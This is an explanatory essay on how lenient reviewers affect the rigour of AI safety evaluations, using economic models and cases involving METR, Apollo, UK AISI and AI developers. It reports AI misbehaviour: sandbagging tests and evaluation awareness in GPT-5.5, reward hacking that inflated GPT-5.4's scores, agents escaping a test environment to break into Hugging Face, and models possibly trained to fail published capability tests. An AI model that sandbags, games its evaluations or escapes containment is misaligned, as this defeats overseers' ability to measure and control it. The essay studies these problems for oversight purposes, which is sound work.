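# How Lenient Review Affects the Rigour of AI Evaluations

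## Who tests AI models and who judges the tests

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for unsafe behaviour, such as deceiving users. Someone then has to judge whether the results support the company's conclusion, usually that the model is safe enough to train further, use or release. It isn't obvious whether testing gets worse when that judge accepts weak evidence. Testers may do careful work whoever reads it, and a harsh judge may lead companies to test less or reveal less.

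The *developer* is the company that builds an AI model. The *evaluator* tests the model, and may work inside or outside the developer. The *reviewer* judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. One organisation can be both evaluator and reviewer. For example, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests models and also reviews developers' arguments about their own models.

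### Capability tests, safety tests and elicitation

People in the field use "evaluation", "audit" and "assessment" loosely. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) usefully distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs some of them on cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks that a model tries to break into.

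Safety evaluations measure how a model behaves or whether the safeguards around it work. In one such evaluation, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception in models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately giving bad answers. Apollo let the model understand that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its knowledge. It found almost no sandbagging. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both question-and-answer versions of the test and 99.6% on a further task about strategic deception.

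Capability scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools, training or repeated attempts. On UK AISI's cyber range, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness preserved the relevant context as the interaction grew.

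Success on a test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluator stopped too soon, and the score is the same in both cases. A developer who hopes to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous can therefore benefit from lazy testing.

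### One claim, from test to decision

One example is the question of how much AI speeds up AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The answer matters for safety because faster progress makes the risks of advanced models grow faster too. It also matters for Anthropic's own policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The developer's own staff usually run the first tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its mitigations, with outsiders supporting either stage. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Internal testing matters more than usual for the speed-up question because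 part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Turning the scores into a finding already takes judgement. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given rate of success. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had earned credit through a shortcut. Excluding those successes from the same runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report that accompanied its release in September 2026) put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.5 times or more. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

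Findings go into a *risk report*, in which the developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it drew on five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

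In November 2026 METR published a much deeper investigation. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI itself. The estimate was very uncertain. Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's own team disagreed on some points. Anthropic redacted a good deal of the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially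 sensitive and could help others go faster.

Anthropic still decided for itself whether it had crossed the thresholds in its policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the findings with that policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of where it stood. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its models meet its thresholds. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and released the model with what the company called its strongest safeguards yet.

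Governments mostly have a limited role in this process. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). When NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* appeared in autumn 2026, no one required developers to hire outside evaluators; the EU's AI Act only recommends it. Public authorities can still act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI that November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The public sees only what developers and evaluators publish.

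### Producing facts and judging them

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, proposed in 2026 to separate *fact generation* from *evidence analysis*. Fact generation includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities and hiring someone to break into a developer's computers to test their security. Evidence analysis means working out what the facts together imply about the risk. One of his examples is METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. Some projects do both, including METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

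Shlegeris thinks testing AI models and judging the tests call for very different skills. He also suspects that during the most dangerous period, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. An analyst would then usually be several steps removed from whoever took a given measurement. He finds it odd that people so often group the two jobs together, and cites as an example *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which defines an audit as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. Combining the jobs has some merit, since a reviewer who has run such tests knows where they tend to fail, but it can hide which job was done badly.

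The people who produce facts about a model and the analysts who interpret them tend to go wrong in different ways. Those who produce the facts have a reason to stop testing early. Another week of elicitation takes money and staff time and could turn a reassuring result into an alarming one, and readers of the final score probably won't notice if it is skipped. Analysts are tempted to take the developer's facts as given and to phrase doubts gently, because the developer supplied those facts and can decline to supply more.

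Analysts also have to decide who bears the burden of proof when a developer discloses little or nothing. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little. According to Shlegeris, this made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. A rating based on a best guess might have been more believable, but it would have let a company whose security is worse than outsiders would guess benefit from staying quiet.

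### What makes a review lenient

People who complain about lenient review may mean that reviewers ask for too little, that they fail to check the work, or that their damning verdicts change nothing.

The *standard of evidence* is how strong the evidence must be before a reviewer accepts a claim, and it can be low even when the report is long. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 models runs to 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complained that the report often gave scores he had no way to interpret. The accompanying model card stated that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", which was Google's judgement of its own evidence. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on Redwood Research's blog that the reports don't establish Google's conclusion that the risk of losing control is low. This doesn't mean the risk is high. A reviewer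 can accept a conclusion and still find fault with the support for it, as both an internal team and METR did with Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. The remedy for a low standard is to write down, before testing begins, which results would support the claim and which would refute it.

A demanding standard achieves little if nobody checks the developer's account. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels, from those that rely most on what the company tells the auditor to those that could rule out significant deception. They judged that the best practice in AI at the start of 2026 had reached only the lowest level and that the top two weren't yet feasible. Access, time and skilled people help auditors check more, but stricter rules don't provide them. *Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer, are one attempt to do so, though a researcher quoted in Boise State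 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objects that none of OpenAI's can read its internal Slack messages.

Even when an evaluation finds a serious problem, there is often no documented response from companies or governments. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. The team classed 179 findings as significant risks, and for 154 of these (86%) they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. Of 211 adverse findings that the team could track, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one of those effects involved binding action.

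The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because it counts a company that fixes a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues point to cases in which UK AISI and CAISI found problems that developers fixed before release. Still, outsiders can't rely on undocumented repairs. Correcting this form of leniency requires a prior commitment about what must follow a bad result, such as a fix and a retest, or a delay, rather than more testing.

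### Honest weakness and cut corners

Evidence can be weak without anyone being at fault. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Apollo met a different difficulty when it tested GPT-5.5. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning records that the model took the situation for a test of its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), compared with 0% in the comparison runs. This *evaluation awareness* leaves open whether GPT-5.5 would behave as well when it saw no sign of a test. Apollo could report the problem, as OpenAI's account of the test does, but couldn't have removed it by carefully running the test again.

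An evaluator or developer cuts corners when it could have done better work but didn't. OpenAI makes a sensible distinction for elicitation. If the harness or budget limited the model's performance and the evaluator could have avoided this, the score doesn't measure the capability in question. If the evaluator pushed elicitation as far as was feasible and the score was still rising, the result is valid as a lower bound, and the evaluator should label it as one.

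An evaluation can get a low score because the science couldn't do better or because someone cut a corner. To tell which, a reviewer has to know what the evaluator tried, what else was available at the time and who controlled the schedule. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. NPR reports that, according to the disclosure standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit and disclosed the shortfall. Better testing was scientifically possible, so the weakness was avoidable, but it's hard to blame SecureBio for it. If anyone cut a corner, it was OpenAI, which controlled access to the model.

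Differences in time and staff also make it harder to judge whether an evaluation was careless. Anthropic's 60-page pilot sabotage report took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, estimated in comments to NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Almost any evaluation could be improved with six months of work, so a reviewer who calls one careless has to say how much effort would have been reasonable for the claim at stake.

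## Why weaker standards can produce weaker tests

Some claims warrant more effort to test than others, but the effort an evaluator actually makes depends partly on what the reviewer will accept. Economists and statisticians have built several models of this problem since about 2000, mostly with courts, regulators and drug companies in mind. Most of the models support the idea that lenient review leads to worse evidence, but for different reasons, some of which fit AI testing better than others.

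### When it pays to cut a corner

Suppose a developer is testing its own model and could save $200,000 by skipping the last round of elicitation. If the reviewer notices, the developer has to repeat the work and release the model late, which costs it $2 million. A developer who cares only about money will skip the round whenever

cost saved > chance of detection × loss on detection

With these numbers the shortcut pays if the chance of detection is below 10%, because 10% of $2 million is $200,000.

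Suppose the reviewer checks the underlying records of one evaluation in four and spots a shortcut half the time. The chance of detection is 12.5%, and the developer does the work. If the reviewer gets busier and checks only one in six, the chance falls to about 8% and the developer skips the work. A low standard of evidence has the same effect as rare checking, because the reviewer accepts the result even after seeing the shortcut. The size of the developer's loss from detection matters just as much. If detection costs the developer only $1 million, the reviewer has to catch 20% of shortcuts to deter them, and if it costs nothing, no amount of checking will deter them.

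The temptation is probably larger than this, because more elicitation might also reveal a dangerous ability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the last round would do so and delay the release at a cost of $20 million. Skipping the round then saves the developer another $1 million on average, or $1.2 million in all, and the reviewer would have to catch 60% of shortcuts to make careful work the cheaper choice. That rate seems unachievable, since a skipped test leaves little evidence for a reviewer to find. The alternative is a bigger penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the developer would have to lose $12 million when caught.

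These figures are made up, and few managers would do the sum explicitly. But someone has to decide whether staff spend another week on a test, and that person will have some idea whether anyone would notice if they didn't.

### Choosing a test that only just convinces

A developer can also do all the work it promised but choose a weak test, one that dangerous models often pass. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much the choice of test can sway a decision, even when the person judging the evidence is perfectly rational and knows how the test was chosen. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the full outcome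 honestly.

With no investigation the judge convicts nobody, and with a perfect one she convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. In every hundred cases, this incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge therefore puts the chance of guilt after an incriminating result at exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. A more accurate investigation would produce fewer convictions, and a less accurate one would no longer convince her.

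The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who wants a reviewer to approve as many models as possible. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, that safe models always pass the test, and that the reviewer knows how good the test is. Let c be the share of dangerous models that the test catches. Out of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and pass, while 200 × (1 − c) are dangerous and pass anyway. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that it passed, is

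200(1 − c) / [800 + 200(1 − c)]

A reviewer who tolerates a chance of danger t will approve the model if this fraction is no greater than t. Multiplying both sides by the denominator gives

200(1 − c) ≤ 800t + 200t(1 − c)

and collecting the terms in (1 − c) gives

1 − c ≤ 4t / (1 − t)

The left-hand side is the share of dangerous models that the test misses. Each miss means an extra approval, so the evaluator chooses a test that misses as many dangerous models as the reviewer allows. If the reviewer tolerates a 5% chance of danger, the test can miss 4 × 0.05 / 0.95, or 21%, of dangerous models and has to catch the other 79%.

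| Chance of danger the reviewer tolerates | Share of dangerous models the test must catch | Models approved per 1,000 | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 56% | 889 | 89 |
| 5% | 79% | 842 | 42 |
| 1% | 96% | 808 | 8 |

The reviewer in the top row already thinks the chance of danger is only 20%, so will approve every model without a test. The evaluator has no reason to run one, because a test could only reduce the number of approvals. The same happens when the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to block a release. The evaluator's best strategy is then to provide no evidence, because the model will be approved by default.

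Testing is free in this example, yet the evaluator prefers a worse test to a perfect one, so a bigger evaluation budget wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

Trusting the developer has the same effect as lowering the standard. A reviewer who believed only 4% of models were dangerous would require no test, even with a 5% tolerance. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information one gives the other. This is a reason to worry about reviewers who come to share a developer's eagerness to release.

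The example makes the reviewer's job easier than it is in practice in two ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that nobody can hide or distort a result, whereas a developer may be able to run several tests and report the most flattering. They also assume that the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. A reviewer of AI evaluations rarely knows what share of dangerous models a test would catch, since there are few models of known dangerousness to try it on. The example also understates the downside of strictness, because its safe models always pass, whereas a real test that catches more dangerous models will usually raise more false alarms too.

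### Which products come up for review

A weak standard can also attract worse products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that wrongly finds an ineffective drug effective 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work can expect to earn only $5 million from the $10 million trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect to earn $50 million, so it runs the trial. If there are then twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial recognises an effective drug 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs don't work. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% makes the ineffective drugs unprofitable again.

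Bates and colleagues then apply this to simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. For a drug that would earn $10 billion, a company that submitted a placebo would lose $44 million on average if the regulator required two successful trials. If one success out of two were enough, it would gain $444 million on average. The second rule is laxer than the FDA's usual practice, but they point out that the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

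This calculation leaves out important things, as the paper acknowledges. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug, patients may sue, and a company that sells placebos may get a bad reputation. Companies also seldom know for certain that a drug doesn't work. Companies in the model can't influence the result by running the trial badly, so the paper bears on which products they submit but has little to do with how carefully anyone tests them.

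Deterrence looks weaker for AI. Testing deters a developer from submitting a dangerous model only if the test costs more than the value of the release multiplied by the chance that the model wrongly passes. If the test costs $1 million and the release is worth $1 billion, the test would have to pass fewer than one dangerous model in a thousand. It would be surprising if any current evaluation were that reliable. The developer has also already paid to build the model by the time of the test, so that expense no longer deters submission. Reviewers therefore can't assume that developers will hold back dangerous models.

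Bates and colleagues propose replacing all-or-nothing approval with a cap on profits that rises with the strength of the evidence. They set the terms so that a company with a worthless product can never expect to earn back the cost of its trial. They prove that a regulator who has no idea how many products are bad, and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case, has to offer terms of this kind. A company with a good drug needn't lose much, because its evidence strengthens quickly as the trial gets bigger, and it would choose a trial large enough to earn nearly the full profit. AI reviewers could similarly accept modest evidence for a limited release and require stronger evidence for a general one.

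### Rules that encourage people to look

Stricter rules can help even when nobody wants to mislead the reviewer. Li (2001), in *A Theory of Conservatism*, considers a group choosing between two options using evidence that its members collect separately. Each member does their own research but the whole group benefits from it, so everyone does too little. Li proposes that the group commit in advance to a conservative rule of rejecting the option it is inclined to favour unless the evidence for that option substantially outweighs the evidence against it. Members then gather more evidence and the group makes better decisions.

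Five teams at a developer might each test a model for a different risk, all hoping that it will be released. If the company will release the model on weak evidence of safety, each team can leave the work to the other four. If the company requires stronger evidence, teams that want the release have to produce it. The company has to commit to this standard before testing begins, because once it has the results, it will be tempted to make whichever decision they favour, even if only slightly.

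*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) reviews later work in this area and treats over-caution as a partial remedy for weak incentives. But in the model of *Information Acquisition in Committees*, a large enough committee does best with an undistorted rule, one that just follows the evidence. The case for extra strictness therefore depends on how many people gather evidence and what the others can see of their work, and nobody has worked this out for AI developers.

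Stephenson (2008), in *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law*, asks what evidence a court should require before it lets a government agency act. A court can encourage research by forbidding the agency to act unless it produces supporting evidence. It can also encourage research by letting the agency act even when the evidence is unfavourable, because an agency that expects unfavourable evidence to stop it from acting may prefer not to look. Similarly, an AI developer may avoid looking for worrying results if such a result is certain to block a release.

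Both approaches distort the court's decision. It either blocks some good policies for lack of proof or allows some policies despite evidence against them. If the policy is to release a dangerous AI model, allowing it could be disastrous, so a reviewer would want a milder version, such as letting the developer fix the fault and test again.

Stephenson also considers a court that makes research effort the condition for acting, whatever the results. Of the rules in this literature, this one seems to suit capability tests best, because an evaluator who has to show effort gains nothing by stopping early.

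### Weak rules about safety itself

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) does not make the same argument about AI, although its title suggests that it does. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the system safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company, and both always comply. The model includes no tests, and nobody has to prove that the system is safe.

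They find that a weak minimum imposed on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. In their simplest version, every cost and revenue figure is 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, the general-purpose company contributes nothing, because it realises that the specialist will have to reach that level regardless. The specialist does the minimum, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

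Setting minimums for both companies can avoid this. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, requiring 0.5 from the first company and a final level of 1 from the second makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part. By analogy, a reviewer who makes demands only of the outside evaluator might lead the developer's own testers to do less, but this is a guess that the model can't confirm.

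### Random checks and private tests

Reviewers can deter more shortcuts on the same budget by being unpredictable. Suppose a reviewer can afford to recheck one evaluation in five, and a recheck finds 60% of shortcuts. If the reviewer picks evaluations at random after they come in, every evaluator who takes a shortcut has a 12% chance of being caught. In the example of the $200,000 saving, that is enough to keep all of them honest. If the reviewer announces the choice beforehand, the one evaluator in five who expects a recheck works carefully, and the other four can take shortcuts without being caught. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tried random rechecks.

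Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), study a related problem, in which developers train their models to do well on a published test and neglect everything else. They prove that no fixed, published test can give a developer a reason to improve its model at tasks outside the test. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private collection, the developer does best by improving across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of, as long as the developer believes they could be in the collection.

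A secret test becomes less secret with each use, because every round shows the developer something about what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues put an upper limit on the resulting harm that is proportional to n / (n + N), where n is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of possible tasks. If there are 1,000 possible tasks and each round reveals 20, this fraction is 17% after ten rounds and 50% after fifty. Using fewer tasks per round reveals less each time but makes the scores noisier. Fresh tasks of the same kinds help only for a while, so the evaluator has to keep adding new kinds.

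In the paper, the evaluator serves the public and the developer wants a high score. When a test measures dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a low score instead, and could train its model to fail the published tasks while leaving similar abilities intact. Private tests should make that harder too. But they don't prevent an evaluator from being careless with them, so the reviewer still needs random rechecks.

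### Where strictness stops helping

The developer can always decline to take part. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), as in the work of Bates and colleagues, the regulator announces the test and the company then decides whether to submit anything. The company stays out if meeting the standard costs more than approval is worth. Some companies with good products will stay out, and Bates and colleagues note that risk-averse companies may do so even when their drugs work. They also show that for less profitable drugs, the usual 5% error rate is stricter than necessary to keep out the useless ones, and deprives patients of some effective treatments.

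Voluntary review is much more fragile, because a developer who turns the reviewer away can release the model anyway. Suppose a favourable review is worth $5 million to the developer in reputation, an unfavourable one costs it $20 million, and hosting the reviewer costs $1 million. If there is a 10% chance of an unfavourable review, the developer gains $1.5 million on average by inviting the reviewer. If a stricter standard raises that chance to 20%, the developer loses $1 million on average and has no financial reason to invite the reviewer. The value developers place on a favourable review therefore roughly limits how strict a reviewer without legal powers can be.

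One way round this is to make testing cheaper for the developer without accepting weaker results. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) reports that some researchers have modelled a regulator who pays part of the cost of a company's experiments. For AI, public money could pay for computing time or outside evaluators. This would help with the $1 million hosting cost but would not address the fear of a bad verdict.

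Some evaluators also want to get the answer right, so the persuasion example doesn't describe them. They would use the best available test under any of the standards in the table. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's general theory, an evaluator who gains from making the reviewer more certain, in whichever direction, does best by revealing everything. A lenient reviewer does less harm to these evaluators' work, although they still depend on the developer for access and time.

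Other evaluators may want to find danger, perhaps because alarming results bring attention and funding. They are in the same position as the original prosecutor. If 20% of models are dangerous and the reviewer blocks any model that is at least 50% likely to be dangerous, this evaluator would like a test that flags all 200 dangerous models in a thousand and 200 safe ones as well. Half the flagged models would then be dangerous, which is just enough for the reviewer to block them all. Reviewers who demand strong evidence of safety but accept weak evidence of danger will get tests that wrongly flag many safe models.

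Finally, a strict rule about form mostly produces paperwork. Evaluators put effort into whatever the reviewer checks, and the length of a report or the number of tests is easier to check than their quality. Stephenson's idea of requiring effort has the same problem. A reviewer might sensibly insist on a bigger token budget, since one helped so much on UK AISI's cyber range, but an evaluator could use 100 million tokens on a model stuck in a loop with broken tools. It would be better to require the evaluator to show that the same set-up finds a dangerous ability in a model known to have it.

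### When the evidence is missing

A developer who can't or won't meet a standard may leave the evidence out, and the reviewer then has to either give a bad score or base the score on a best guess. In the AI Lab Watch case that Buck Shlegeris described, the bad score made the ratings somewhat less credible, but a score based on a best guess can reward a developer for withholding evidence.

A best guess needn't reward silence, though. Suppose three developers would score 80, 50 and 20 out of 100 for security if everyone knew the facts. If all three stay silent and a reviewer gives each the average of 50, the worst one gains 30 points. But the developer at 80 has a reason to disclose. Once it does, the average of the other two is 35, so the developer at 50 has a reason to disclose too. That leaves only the developer at 20, whose score the reviewer can now guess correctly. A best guess that takes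 account of who stays silent may therefore end up close to assuming the worst.

Assuming the worst about developers who disclose little works only if they can easily prove their scores and have no innocent reason for keeping quiet. Security is a difficult case because a detailed account of a company's defences could help attackers, and Google may have disclosed little for such reasons. Shlegeris thinks a developer can discredit a pessimistic rating most easily among its own employees, who have private information and can see where the rating is wrong. He expects people would be hard to persuade to accept ratings that assume the worst, but he leans towards trying.

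Reviewers who decide whether a model may go ahead have an easier option, because they can refuse without assuming the worst. In the persuasion example, a reviewer with no test result thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If the reviewer tolerates only a 5% chance, that honest best guess is enough reason to refuse, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

An organisation that only publishes ratings can't refuse anything, so its only leverage is the score. It could still give two scores, one for its best guess about how secure the company is and one for how much the company has shown. Google might have received a decent score for the first and a poor one for the second. Employees who knew that Google's security was good would have had little reason to object to either.

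## What evaluators gain and lose by being strict

An evaluator can always run a stricter test than the reviewer demands, but whether it does depends partly on what it stands to lose. Most outside evaluators get access, and often computing power, from the companies they assess, and some of their staff may want to work at those companies one day. Other incentives favour harsh verdicts. Most of the evidence on these incentives comes from disclosed conflicts of interest and a handful of episodes, so it shows their direction much more clearly than their strength.

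### Who pays the evaluator

The most obvious conflict of interest is payment. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new state laws on AI auditors, points out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

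METR avoids this conflict by accepting no compensation for its model evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk assessments. Most of its money comes from donors, and a small part from advising the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026. It needs a lot of money because it competes with AI companies for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes of METR explains that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at those companies.

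Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as part of building a field that resembles larger, established industries. Apollo has a point, since donors might not pay for every evaluation if all powerful models needed a thorough outside one. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, similarly says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model. Fees would do less harm if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own, and experts raise concerns about this in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

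Commercial evaluators may have more at stake than the fee for one evaluation. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to run model evaluations and adversarial tests, and a consultancy may hope to sell the same client other work. In November, OpenAI took on several outside assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The refusal may be a sign that Goodfire is independent or that it hoped for a higher price.

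A developer's own testers have the best access to its models, but they also risk the most by being strict, because their employer controls their pay and can dismiss them. Developers can partly address this by testing each other's models. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models. A rival has no commercial reason to judge a model too favourably. But two companies that test each other can retaliate for harsh results, and neither is likely to show the other its unreleased models.

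Government institutes don't need the developers' money, but UK AISI and CAISI still need OpenAI's consent, because their agreements with it are voluntary. Even so, CAISI found two embarrassing security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reported that the attack CAISI built on them succeeded about half the time.

Officials also answer to politicians. Andrew Freedman notes in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* that CAISI's leaders report to the Commerce Secretary. He argues for adding accredited private testers who would lose their accreditation if they stopped being independent. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC, so any political pressure on CAISI at present probably favours leniency.

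### Access, computing credits and deadlines

The hope of future access probably influences evaluators more than money does. An evaluator can find another donor, but only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model. Of the 15 model evaluations that METR lists, 12 involved the developer. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can make external evaluations less rigorous. An evaluator may also soften its findings to keep the access it has. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to do this even when nobody censors them. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed the tests but didn't control the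 computing, data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. This result doesn't show that any team changed a finding, and it follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without a provider's approval.

METR's history is the best evidence that developers don't simply punish strictness. In May, METR (2026) judged that the automated-research section of Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the analysis. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator.

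Anthropic had other reasons not to cut METR off, however. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public alarm was high, Anthropic's chief executive had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and dropping such a prominent critic would have looked terrible. A small, little-known evaluator might fare worse after a review like METR's.

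Developers can also offer more access as a reward. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. According to Reuters, Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights once SecureBio has reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Nothing suggests that Anthropic will make this depend on a favourable review, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will make the decision.

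METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes adds that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't running a particular evaluation. Elicitation is expensive, so the tokens make better tests possible, but METR could lose them if it fell out with a supplier. Losing the tokens should worry METR less than losing access to unreleased models, because it could use donations to pay for computing on models already on sale.

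Deadlines can weaken an evaluation even when nobody wants a lenient result. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. A rushed capability test tends to reassure because it misses abilities, but a rushed investigation like this one can err in either direction. Evaluators who refuse such terms may get no access at all, which is a strong reason to accept the terms and disclose the limits.

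### Jobs, friends and donors

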